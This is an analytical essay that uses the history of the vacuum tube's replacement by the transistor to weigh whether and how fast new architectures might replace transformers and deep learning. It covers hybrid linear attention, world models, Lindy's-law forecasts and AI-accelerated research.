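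Gallium arsenide was a less radical departure. It is a semiconductor in which electrons move faster than in silicon, so transistors made from it can switch faster. In 1989 Air & Space Forces Magazine described a Defense Department programme to replace silicon devices with gallium arsenide ones in eleven weapon systems. Cray, by then the most famous designer of supercomputers, used it for his Cray-3. The project had cost more than $200 million by the time its only buyer cancelled the order in December 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Cancels Supercomputer in Blow to Cray*. Cray's company went bankrupt in March 1995.

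Smith (1995), in *CASH-STARVED CRAY COMPUTER CLOSES, SEEKS CHAPTER 11*, blames brittle gallium arsenide for much of the delay and expense. The company had to acquire its own chip factory and then spend more time getting enough chips to work. Meanwhile, Cray's former company brought out the C90, a silicon machine with similar performance. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Genius Hits Snag* (1995) reports that customers could by then combine hundreds of cheap silicon microprocessors instead. Gallium arsenide also lacked an oxide as useful as silicon's, so nobody had a practical way to make MOS transistors from it. It found a lasting use in radar and communications.

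Able people with money and patient customers were not enough to prevent these failures when the device was hard to make and silicon kept improving. Poor management seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Logue and Cray had both done very well with transistors. Logue did think, though, that the Josephson project had been too badly run for anyone to judge the technology.

One success and four failures do not give a success rate of one in five, because each case was chosen for its outcome. A sample collected for another purpose is more useful. In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2011) studied 36 technologies in seven markets. They found that technologies that initially performed worse than older ones rarely disrupted established firms, and that many rivals coexisted without one displacing the other. Sometimes the lead in performance switched more than once. Even this sample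 probably overstates how often challengers succeed, since it would be unlikely to include a device like the cryotron, which never reached the market.

### Silicon's long run

Silicon transistors overtook germanium ones in about 1966, and sixty years later they still do nearly all the world's computing. Tubes dominated electronics for a shorter time, about 48 years counting from the first high-vacuum triodes in 1912 to the computers of 1960. The history of electronics is therefore at least as strong a precedent for a dominant technology lasting as for its being replaced.

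Mody quotes the IBM physicist Robert Keyes, who wrote in 2008 that no solid-state rival to the transistor had appeared in four decades. In 1975, however, Keyes had thought Josephson devices were the most likely route to much larger and faster computers.

Together, the two precedents give one replacement in about 108 years of dominance. If replacements happened at a constant rate r per year, the chance of one within t years would be

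1 − exp(−rt)

With r at 1/108, that comes to about 9% per decade. But this rate is based on a single event, so the usual 95% range runs from about 0.2% to 40% per decade, which is compatible with almost any opinion about AI. The calculation also assumes that tubes and silicon are a fair sample of dominant technologies, but tubes were chosen because transistors replaced them.

The count also depends on what one calls a technology. IBM's committee compared Josephson chips with silicon chips made of bipolar transistors, the family that includes the junction transistor. Silicon beat the Josephson junction, but MOS transistors, which are also made of silicon, have since displaced bipolar ones almost everywhere. Counting circuit types rather than materials would therefore give more replacements in the same sixty years. The same ambiguity affects any count for AI, where a new method might replace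 attention, the transformer or deep learning as a whole.

### The conditions behind the tube's replacement

Anyone arguing that a replacement in AI would take a similar course has to know which conditions shaped the replacement of the tube and whether they hold for AI. Five seem important: the tube had a known physical limit, the transistor had room to improve, AT&T licensed it openly, some buyers would pay for early transistors, and transistors did the same job as tubes. An observer in 1950 could have seen the limit, the buyers and the shared job, but could only have guessed at the transistor's room to improve and the open licensing.

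Vacuum tubes were limited by the hot cathode, whose faults better design could reduce but not remove. Limits are not always this clear. When IBM's Josephson programme began, many engineers expected heat to prevent silicon circuits from shrinking much further. Mody reports that by 1980 the industry had dealt with this problem better than anyone had hoped.

The transistor's room for improvement was probably the condition that mattered most, but it was also the hardest to judge in advance. In 1950 engineers could see that the transistor needed no heater and could be very small. They could not have known that silicon's oxide would make mass production possible, because Frosch's furnace accident was still five years away. Engineers would soon see similar advantages in the cryotron, which was also small, used little power and seemed suited to making whole circuits at once.

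Buyers were easier to identify, since the trade press had named the likely uses in 1948 and the armed forces were interested. But all four unsuccessful challengers also had paying customers or government money, so early buyers may be necessary but do not guarantee success.

Only hints of AT&T's licensing were visible at the time. The antitrust lawsuit against the company was already under way, but its first symposium and standard licences were still one or two years away. Without those licences, the transistor would probably still have replaced the tube, but more slowly and with fewer new firms.

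Bell Labs' tubeless radio had already shown that transistors could do the job of tubes, so designers could replace the tubes in a product one stage at a time. A Josephson junction was also a switch, but once switched, it stayed that way until its current stopped. A computer made of these junctions needed liquid helium and an alternating power supply that reset every gate in each cycle. So a new component can do the same job as the old one but need a different system around it.

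The fact that transistors and tubes did the same job also explains only part of the transistor's importance. Nagler and colleagues quote the economist Richard Nelson, who argued in 1962 that the transistor had mattered most for making new products economical, such as very compact computers, rather than for replacing tubes in existing ones. Someone in 1950 who considered only which tubes the transistor could replace would have missed much of its eventual market.

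All five conditions come from looking back at a single success, which cannot show that any of them was necessary. The failures can show that a condition is not sufficient, as they do for early buyers. A forecast by analogy is better supported if it draws on several cases. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict decisions in eight conflicts. Unaided, the experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. When they listed similar cases and someone else derived a forecast from the outcomes, accuracy rose to 46%. It reached only 60% even among experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may also have known more, and results for conflicts may not apply to technologies.

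### A forecast from the middle of the change

In 1958, with the replacement well under way, forecasters still underestimated its speed. TIME reported that electronics experts expected semiconductor sales to grow 34% a year, from about $195 million that year to $350 million in 1960. Sales passed that level a year early, reaching $401.6 million in 1959 by Tilton's figures. *The Transistor* gives 1960 sales as $542 million, 55% more than the forecast.

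These experts had ten years of experience with the transistor and could see computer makers switching to it. Their mistake suggests that even people who correctly identify a successor may underestimate how fast its sales will grow. But this is only one forecast, and Sperry Rand's prediction for magnetic amplifiers, made two years earlier, was far too optimistic. If experts expect too little of the winner and too much of the losers, a later forecaster can't correct for their errors by adjusting every forecast in the same direction.

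### How writers on AI have used the comparison

Loukides (2024), in *Vacuum Tubes and Transistors*, draws a lesson about safety from amateur radio. A high-power tube can survive a lot of misuse, but a transistor can fail if it exceeds its limits for a millionth of a second. A 1,500-watt transistor amplifier therefore contains sensors and computers that shut it down when something goes wrong. Loukides argues that AI applications need similar protection because they are becoming too complex for people to watch directly. They need to monitor themselves, alert a person to trouble and stop automatically if errors continue, and people must also be able to shut them down by hand.

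The advice is sensible, but the history of the transistor does little to support it. A transistor in a hearing aid needed no such protection. The amplifier needs protection because it concentrates a lot of heat in a tiny area, not because a new device replaced an old one. Loukides has better evidence in Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software made $440 million worth of mistakes on its first day. The software acted faster than people could correct it, which is much closer to the problem that worries him.

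Loukides compares AI to the transistor, while the novelist Robin Sloan compares it to the vacuum tube in *The bigger story* (2026). Responding to a pluggable tube module from IBM's 604 calculator, Sloan points out that "the vacuum tube" was a series of refinements made over decades. He expects AI to improve for decades too, rather than be finished in three or five years.

Tubes show that a technology can keep improving for decades, and silicon is an even better example. But tubes were replaced despite their long improvement. IBM turned away from tubes for new products only nine years after it introduced the 604, and RCA's nuvistor tube came out two years after that. An engineer who looked only at how quickly tubes were improving would have had no warning that their main market was about to disappear.

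Sloan might not see this as an objection, because he regards punch cards, tubes, laptops and language models as parts of one long story. On that view, a successor to the transformer would be another of the improvements he expects. This makes his forecast more likely to come true, but we can't use it to estimate how long any particular method will last.

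## What might replace today's AI methods

The counterpart to the vacuum tube in today's AI could be either the attention layers inside the transformer or deep learning as a whole. Engineers have already replaced most of the attention layers in some of the best models that anyone can download. Nobody has a working substitute for deep learning, and most proposals for going beyond today's methods would keep much of it.

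A model without attention would still split text into tokens (words or parts of words), pass them through dozens of layers and learn by predicting the next token. Most of its weights would do the same job as in today's models, because most weights in a large transformer are outside attention, in layers that process each token separately. If something replaced deep learning, only the tasks, the tests, some of the data and perhaps the chips would stay the same.

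### Why attention gets expensive

For every token, an attention layer calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far to find the relevant ones, then collects information from their values. For token number t, the output is

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ

where vᵢ is the value of token i and aᵢ is that token's share of the total. The share is proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where q is the query, kᵢ is token i's key and d is the length of a key. Researchers call this full attention or softmax attention.

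Token number t needs t comparisons, so a text of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2. A thousand tokens need about 500,000 comparisons and a million tokens need about 500 billion, so a text a thousand times as long needs about a million times as many comparisons.

A more efficient kind of attention saves little computation on short texts. In a plain transformer layer that represents each token with D numbers, applying the weights to one token takes about 24D² operations, and attending to t earlier tokens takes about 4tD. The two are equal when t is 6D. If D is 8,000, that is 48,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel.

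Long texts also take a lot of memory. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. Each layer has many sets of keys and values, called heads. If a key and a value have 128 numbers each, every token adds 256 numbers per head, and a million tokens add 256 million. The chip has to read the whole store for each new token. Designers can compress the store or share it between heads, but it still grows with the text.

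The essay *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that exact attention needs time that grows roughly with the square of the input length, if a standard conjecture about computation is true. Better programming therefore can't remove this growth, and a layer that avoids it has to calculate something other than exact attention.

### A memory of fixed size

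A linear-attention layer doesn't store every key and value. It keeps one table of numbers, S, and adds each new token to it:

S ← S + vkᵀ

The layer reads the table by multiplying it by a query. In Kimi K3, a large Chinese model released in July 2026, the table has 128 rows and 128 columns per head, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Those 16,384 numbers are as many as full attention would store for 64 tokens. After a million tokens, the table is still the same size, while full attention would store more than 15,000 times as many numbers. Each token takes the same amount of work, so total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. State-space layers, such as those in the 2023 design Mamba, also carry a fixed-size memory forward and let old contents fade.

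The drawback is that stored items interfere with one another. Suppose keys have only two numbers, and a layer stores the value 10 under the key (1, 0) and the value 20 under (0.6, 0.8). The memory becomes 10 × (1, 0) + 20 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (22, 16). Reading it with the first key gives 22 instead of 10, and reading it with the second gives 26 instead of 20. Keys that don't overlap avoid the problem, but a layer with 128 numbers per key can have at most 128 such keys.

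Newer layers first check what the memory already holds for a key and store only the difference:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

With β at 1, the second reading in the example comes out as exactly 20, but the first comes out as 18.4, which is still badly wrong. This "delta rule" keeps new information accurate at the expense of old. Kimi Delta Attention, the version the Chinese company Moonshot AI developed for its Kimi models, also controls more finely which parts of the memory fade.

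Full attention has no such interference because it stores each token separately. The interference explains the main weakness researchers have found in linear attention. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that linear attention does about as well as full attention on most tasks but is worse at retrieving particular facts from a text.

### What hybrid models have achieved

Many model makers now mix linear-attention and full-attention layers, much as television makers mixed tubes and transistors. *Every Attention Matters* describes a model that repeats several linear-attention layers followed by one full-attention layer. The researchers trained models with different layer patterns and fitted curves to predict error from the amount of computing used in training. The hybrids consistently had lower error than models with only full attention, and seven linear layers to one full layer worked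 well when training used a lot of computing.

In hybrids, the full-attention layers seem to do work that the linear layers can't. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the linear layers help build the query and the full-attention layers look up the answer. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that even exponentially many extra linear layers add little to what a few full-attention layers can do. Such proofs concern specially constructed problems, so they don't show how often ordinary text needs the ability that linear layers lack. But they make it less likely that designers can remove full attention entirely.

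Designers also have to decide where to put the full-attention layers. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats this as choosing K layers out of L. A model with 32 layers that keeps 8 has about 10.5 million possible arrangements, too many to test one by one.

The most direct comparison with full attention comes from Moonshot's Kimi Team. *Kimi Linear* (2025) presents a model with 48 billion weights as the first hybrid to outperform full attention under fair comparisons, on both short and long texts. According to the model card, it scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, with texts of only about 4,000 tokens, and ran at about the speed of full attention. On RULER, which tests the use of information scattered through a long text, it scored 84.3 at 128,000 tokens and ran about four times as fast as full attention. At a million tokens, it generated text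 6.3 times as fast as a model with a compressed form of full attention.

The speeds fit the arithmetic above, with no gain on short texts and a large one on long texts. A quarter of the attention layers in this design still use full attention. A hybrid like this therefore cuts the computation for attention to about a quarter, but that computation still grows with the square of the text's length. The more than fourfold speedup at a million tokens presumably comes from the smaller store, which lets one server handle more requests at once.

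Moonshot has a stake in its own design, and MiniMax, a Chinese competitor, had just reached the opposite conclusion. MiniMax used linear attention in its M1 model but went back to full attention for M2. *Beyond Standard LLMs*, an essay by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, reports that the team switched back because linear attention seemed fine on regular prompts but was inaccurate in reasoning and multi-turn conversations. Raschka thought this reversal might have been the end of linear attention if Kimi Linear hadn't appeared in the same month.

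Kimi K3 showed that a hybrid could work at the largest scale. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, with 2.8 trillion parameters instead of 48 billion. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention (SemiAnalysis, *Inference Dashboard / Model*). Kimi's announcement reports a roughly 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency over the previous model, K2. Some of that gain came from better data, better training and a design that uses only a small part of the network for each token, so the figure doesn't show how much the new attention contributed.

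When Amazon launched its model Ergo, it published scores for K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, alongside scores for closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Amazon, 2026). The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on the first attempt.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 |
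| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| Amazon's unpublished software tasks | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 40.8 | 55.3 |

K3.1 Pro leads on the public programming test and is far behind on the other two. These results don't show whether its attention layers help or hurt, because the companies trained the models on different data with different amounts of computing, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their designs. Amazon also had a reason to stress its own unpublished tasks, on which Ergo scored 65.4 and beat every other open-weight model Amazon tested.

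### Which leading models are hybrids

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so outsiders can see how it works. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks K3.1 Pro first among them on 3 December 2026, with 337 points on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model whose design is a trade secret, led overall with 368. Kimi says K3.1 Pro is in the same three-trillion-parameter class as K3 and can read the same million tokens at once. It is therefore very probably a hybrid like K3, which would mean that the best open-weight model is no longer an ordinary transformer.

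Hybrids are still a minority. LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* sorts 101 models, nearly all of them open-weight, as of about the beginning of September 2026. Fifteen combine attention with linear-attention layers, and seven use Mamba or similar layers. One of these 22, a small model called xLSTM 7B, is the only model on the list with no attention at all. The other 21 are hybrids and make up about a fifth of the list, though several are versions of the same Qwen or Nemotron model. Another 27 models make a milder change, limiting attention in some layers to nearby text. Altogether, nearly half of the models lack full attention in at least some of their layers.

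Designs that drop attention completely have stayed small. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that Mamba and two similar designs, Hyena and RWKV, stayed under 15 billion parameters and had limited or barely tested ability with long texts.

Competitors have started to copy Moonshot's layers, which is better evidence of their value than Moonshot's own tests. The Chinese company Z.ai used them for 34 of the 45 layers in GLM-5.3-Flash, according to 李 (2026) in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* ("Why do Kimi and DeepSeek appear in the same architecture diagram?"). The other layers use an attention design from a third company, DeepSeek. The *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) records that Ember-1, from the American company Fireworks, inherits K3's whole architecture.

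### The Rush and Frankle wager

Two American researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it would. With less than four weeks to go, he looks almost certain to win, because no model without attention is close to the lead and a hybrid such as K3 can reasonably be called transformer-like.

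Forecasts for the bet differed by a surprising amount. On Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, where people bet play money, the chance of a Frankle win stood at 64% in April 2026. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) gave 98% to a nearly identical question in October 2025, though from only 19 forecasters. Some of the gap may come from doubt about what counts as a transformer. A 1972 colour television with half its tubes replaced by transistors would have been similarly hard to classify. One Manifold trader gave up a bet against transformers because he had come to expect that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on improving reinforcement learning.

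### Text diffusion

Most language models write one token at a time, so a thousand tokens take a thousand passes through the network. A text diffusion model starts with a block of blanks or random tokens and predicts the whole block at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest probability, predicts the rest again, and repeats this until the text is complete. If fifty rounds are enough for a thousand tokens, the model needs a twentieth as many passes, although each pass takes more computation.

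Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion, from May 2025, wrote about 1,500 tokens a second, several times as fast as ordinary models of the time. In Google's comparison with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small conventional model, it scored slightly higher on one programming test (30.9% to 28.5%), slightly lower on another (89.6% to 90.2%), and much lower on difficult science questions (40.4% to 56.5%). In late 2025 a team at the Chinese company Ant Group built LLaDA2.0-flash, a diffusion model with 100 billion parameters. It averaged 73.2 over a range of tests, about the same as the 73.6 of a conventional Qwen model with less than a third as many parameters (30 billion).

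Diffusion language models would replace left-to-right text generation. They usually use transformers, so a company could adopt them without giving up attention.

### Has any alternative found its hearing aid?

Hearing-aid makers bought transistors in 1953 because tubes did poorly at something their customers badly wanted. Four uses of AI might be creating similar demand for alternatives to full attention.

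Processing very long inputs is the best candidate for a successor's first use. Full attention stores keys and values for the input, and the memory they take up is a running cost, like the power for a tube's heater. Linear attention removes most of that cost. The buyer would be the company that runs the model, since it pays for the memory, rather than someone asking a chatbot about a long contract, who doesn't know which layers it has. Z.ai and Fireworks presumably chose Moonshot's layers with these costs in mind, though both also kept some full attention.

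Audio produces long sequences. A minute of CD-quality audio contains 2.6 million samples, and a voice assistant has to reply within a fraction of a second. Cartesia, founded by researchers who developed state-space models, sells speech generators based on them. But engineers can also compress speech to about 50 tokens a second, so that a minute takes only 3,000 tokens. A transformer handles that easily, and many of Cartesia's competitors use this approach.

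In genomics, the Arc Institute's Evo 2 (2025) reads up to a million letters of DNA at once. It has 40 billion parameters and consists mostly of convolutions, layers that combine nearby positions according to a learned pattern, with some attention. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, from the same year, also reads a million letters, but it shortens the sequence before passing it to a transformer. Biologists use both models, so convolutions haven't clearly beaten transformers here either.

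On phones and other small devices, memory is scarce even when the text is short. Liquid AI sells models for these devices in which 10 of the 16 layers are short convolutions and the other 6 are attention. Google's small Gemma models save memory by limiting some attention layers to nearby text.

Customers already pay for alternatives in all four areas, but none dominates any area the way transistors dominated hearing aids by 1956. In each area, shortening the input or restricting attention to part of it is a strong competitor to full attention, and tube makers had no equivalent. Nearly all successful products still use some attention.

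### Llion Jones and the case for a bigger change

Llion Jones, who co-invented the transformer and co-founded the Tokyo company Sakana AI, wants a more radical change than reducing the computation that attention requires. In January 2026 he debated the subject with the philosopher Raphaël Millière at the DLD conference in Munich. According to the summary *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026), Jones described the transformer as more an achievement of engineering than of architecture. He thinks closing the gap with human intelligence will take research without a fixed plan, which the industry now avoids.

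The gap he means is in how much data a system needs. He told the Japanese bank MUFG that a bank may have very little data about a particular client, while generative AI might need a million times as much to do well.

His description of the transformer is plausible. LSTMs, the recurrent networks it replaced, processed a text in order, while a transformer can process all the positions in a training text at once, which suits modern chips. If the transformer succeeded because it runs fast on available chips, a more intelligent design that runs slowly on them may never be tested fairly. Sakana's own candidate, the Continuous Thought Machine, gives each unit of the network a memory of its recent inputs and uses the timing of the units' activity to carry information. It has solved mazes and classified images, but it is far from competing with a leading language model.

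*The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting that another architecture will bring as big a gain as transformers brought over LSTMs.

### Four proposals for learning differently

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argues that a system can't learn how the physical world behaves mainly from text. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, because the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Critics answer that most of the visual data is redundant, since one moment looks much like the next. LeCun replies that this redundancy is what lets a system learn to predict.

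LeCun wants to build world models, which predict what will happen after an action. Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless, because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. In his design, one network reduces each scene to a summary, and a second network predicts the next summary from the current one and the action. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual summaries. If the first network gives every scene the same summary, the predictions are perfect but useless, so designers need extra measures to prevent this.

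Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), built to this design while LeCun worked there, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan a robot arm's movements by predicting the results of possible actions, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar laboratories 65 to 80% of the time. But V-JEPA 2 still consists of transformers trained with deep learning. If LeCun is right, world models would replace language models at the centre of AI, and deep learning would continue.

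David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 for systems that learn mainly from their own experience. Reinforcement learning means trying actions and repeating those that earn a higher reward. They argue that a model that imitates people can't easily get beyond what people know, but an agent that learns from the consequences of its actions can. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that was given only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and surpassed the strongest existing programs by playing against itself. However, a game gives an exact score within minutes, while someone who runs a restaurant gets feedback that is slow, expensive and hard to interpret.

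Developers already use part of this proposal to train language models. After learning from text, the models practise programming and other tasks that a computer can check. Moonshot trained K3 in 51 million small simulated computers, according to codepointer. The proposal's continued learning during use is still missing, because a model's weights usually stay fixed after release.

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, proposed the sharpest break from today's methods. He believes there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million similar units and, in his view, runs one general learning algorithm. The genome is too small to contain detailed instructions for farming or rocket science, yet people with the same basic brain invented both. People also start and run billion-dollar companies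 without help from a more capable being, and Byrnes doesn't consider an AI generally intelligent until it can do the same. He expects the right algorithm to need a thousandth of the training that language models received in 2022, perhaps only as much as a single gaming computer could do.

No working system supports this. Byrnes himself says that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another and that simulations based on them are toys. (He hopes the research keeps failing until people know how to make the result safe.) His argument from the genome is also weaker than it looks. It shows that the algorithm has a short description, but so does the transformer, which took researchers decades to find. New methods also tend to work badly before they work well, which would give some warning. In his favour, experiments have become cheap. A very rough estimate of the computation in a human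 lifetime is 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. If someone proposed such an algorithm, many laboratories could afford to test it at that scale.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks that neural networks are good at recognising patterns but unreliable at applying a rule to every case it covers. Ordinary software has the opposite strengths. It can correctly add numbers it was never tested on, but it is bad at tasks like recognising a cat in a photo. Marcus therefore wants to combine networks with explicit symbols, rules and stores of facts.

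DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) worked this way. When a geometry proof got stuck, a language model suggested an extra point or line to draw, and a rule-based program worked out everything that followed. It solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best earlier program had solved 10. In 2025 Marcus argued that chatbots had also proved him right, because their makers had let them write and run ordinary code. He has a fair point that the combination works, but the network still determines what code to write and what to do with the answer, so the combination has so far strengthened deep learning.

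Only Byrnes's proposal would clearly replace deep learning. The others would change what networks learn from or what software surrounds them.

### The case that present methods will do

The best argument for staying with today's methods is that they are improving quickly. In Amazon's comparison, Anthropic's score on Terminal-Bench Science rose from 9.0% with Opus 4.8 to 61.2% with Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.5 to 67.9% with GPT-6 Astra. On Amazon's unpublished software tasks, which neither company can have trained on, Anthropic's score rose from 40.8% to 85.3% and OpenAI's from 55.3% to 80.8%.

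One of Byrnes's own examples now supports his opponents' case. He compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, to show that an idea can elude researchers for a long time without being impossibly complicated. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI, so whatever language models lack, it evidently doesn't prevent them from contributing to original work at the highest level.

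Language models may also build their own replacements. Kimi reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Some people therefore expect language models to find a better method if one exists. Byrnes thinks they will only be useful tools in the search, as search engines were. Evidence since 2025 makes this look too pessimistic, although tuning a known calculation is much easier than inventing a new way to learn.

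None of this shows where the limit of present methods lies. The tasks in these tests come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, unlike founding a company or learning a bank client's habits from a few records. The meaning of "present methods" also keeps changing. In 2026, a defender of present methods can include reinforcement learning and the use of outside software, which critics of pure language models had been recommending for years.

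### How much a successor would inherit

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that even if language models never become generally intelligent, AI that is could still be close enough to worry about. To judge how new a successor would have to be, he lists the main discoveries behind today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks of several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He compares this history to an evolutionary tree, on which a successor would probably branch off near the top and share most of its ancestry with current models.

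On this view, a method that split off just after the transformer would share four of the six discoveries and have only about nine years of separate work to catch up on. One that split off after 2010 would share three and have sixteen years to catch up on. Much better funding and faster computers could shorten the time needed in either case. LeCun's world models fit the argument well, since V-JEPA 2 already contains transformers, and hybrids and diffusion models fit it well too. Byrnes's algorithm would have split off near the beginning, if it comes from the same line of work at all.

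The transistor owed very little to the triode. It developed from the crystal detectors of early radio, which are about as old as the triode, and the diodes of wartime radar. Physicists had been studying semiconductors for other reasons, so the transistor arrived in 1947 without repeating the forty years of development behind the tube. In 1945 an engineer who knew only tubes might have assumed that a solid amplifier would need all of that development again.

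A successor with a distant ancestry could therefore still arrive soon, which supports Alexander's conclusion even where his picture of the tree is wrong. But the transistor's inventors had a good theory of how electrons move through a crystal before they built anything, and nobody has a comparable theory of the cortex.

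## How fast a successor would spread, and who would build it

Scott Alexander also estimated in Astral Codex Ten when a successor might arrive, using only the age of the present method. He applied Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

### The Lindy estimate

Suppose that a method will lead for some unknown length of time, and that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere within it. If the method has already led for a years, the chance that it leads for at least t more is

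a/(a + t)

This is because the method lasts at least t more years only if at most a/(a + t) of its total time in the lead has passed, and the fraction that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

Transformers date from 2017, so they are nine years old. The chance that they lead for three more years is 9/(9+3), or 75%, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 25%. That chance reaches 50% at nine years. For deep learning, which Alexander dates from 2010, the chance of such an advance reaches 25% at about five years and 50% at sixteen.

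These chances are much higher than the ones from electronics. The rule gives a 53% chance that something overtakes the transformer within ten years, while one replacement in 108 years of tubes and silicon suggested about 9% per decade, with a range up to 40%. Most of the difference is because the transformer is so new. The rule gives silicon transistors, which have led for sixty years, a 14% chance of being overtaken within ten years.

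In December 1947 the triode was 41 years old, so the rule would have given a 25% chance of a replacement by about 1961 and a 50% chance by 1988. All new computer designs used transistors by 1960, slightly before the 25% mark.

The triode fits the rule well only because of the year chosen, so this result hardly tests the rule. A technology will end within another third of its present age only if it is in the last quarter of its life. Counting from 1906 to 1960, the tube's last quarter began in about 1947. In 1920 the rule would have given a 25% chance of a replacement by about 1925, and none came. Someone who applied the rule every year would have seen the replacement arrive within a third of the tube's age at the time in a quarter of the years, and the same is true of any technology. A single case therefore can't show that the rule is wrong.

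The rule also ignores all other evidence. The day after Bardeen and Brattain's first successful test, the rule's answer had barely changed because the triode was only one day older, but people in their laboratory knew much more about the triode's prospects.

Alexander treats his figures as an upper limit on the wait, because AI has more researchers than ever and AI systems are beginning to do research too. This is reasonable if the extra researchers look for new methods, but most of them seem to be improving the current one.

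### Why AI could change faster than electronics

Tube plants could not make transistors, but computer chips can run many different algorithms, and the chips that train transformers already train hybrids, diffusion models and world models. Alexander notes that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they would not have to do again.

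The cost of a single training run supports him. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At the 2025 price used earlier for a human lifetime of computation, 10²⁶ operations cost about $67 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), which is about $109 million a day. It could therefore train a model of that size by a new method for less than a day's spending. Finding a method worth using at that size would cost far more, because most experiments fail.

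Software also doesn't need replacement parts like those that kept tube factories busy for years. A chatbot's users don't own the model, so when its maker switches to a new one, they all switch at once. Companies that have downloaded a model or built a product around its behavior can take longer to switch.

Transistors took more than twenty years to replace receiving tubes, mainly because hearing aids, computers and televisions changed at different times. One language model does many jobs, so if a laboratory replaced the transformer in its main model, chat, translation and programming would all change on the same day. Robots and speech generators often use separate models and could still change at other times.

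### AI that does AI research

AI systems already do much of the work of improving AI, whereas the tube had no part in designing the transistor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase.

The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Both figures are uncertain. The twofold estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

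Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI progress has doubled in pace, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. A model's abilities depend on software and training compute. If software alone caused the doubling, it must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Better software depends on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour has grown, labour must have risen by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra guesses that it has risen about tenfold, because new ideas get harder to find.

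But computing for experiments probably grew too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In Tadepalli's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the rate of progress, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. Progress two to three times as fast would need only two to three times as much labour, provided that research compute grew equally. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing, and he attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI.

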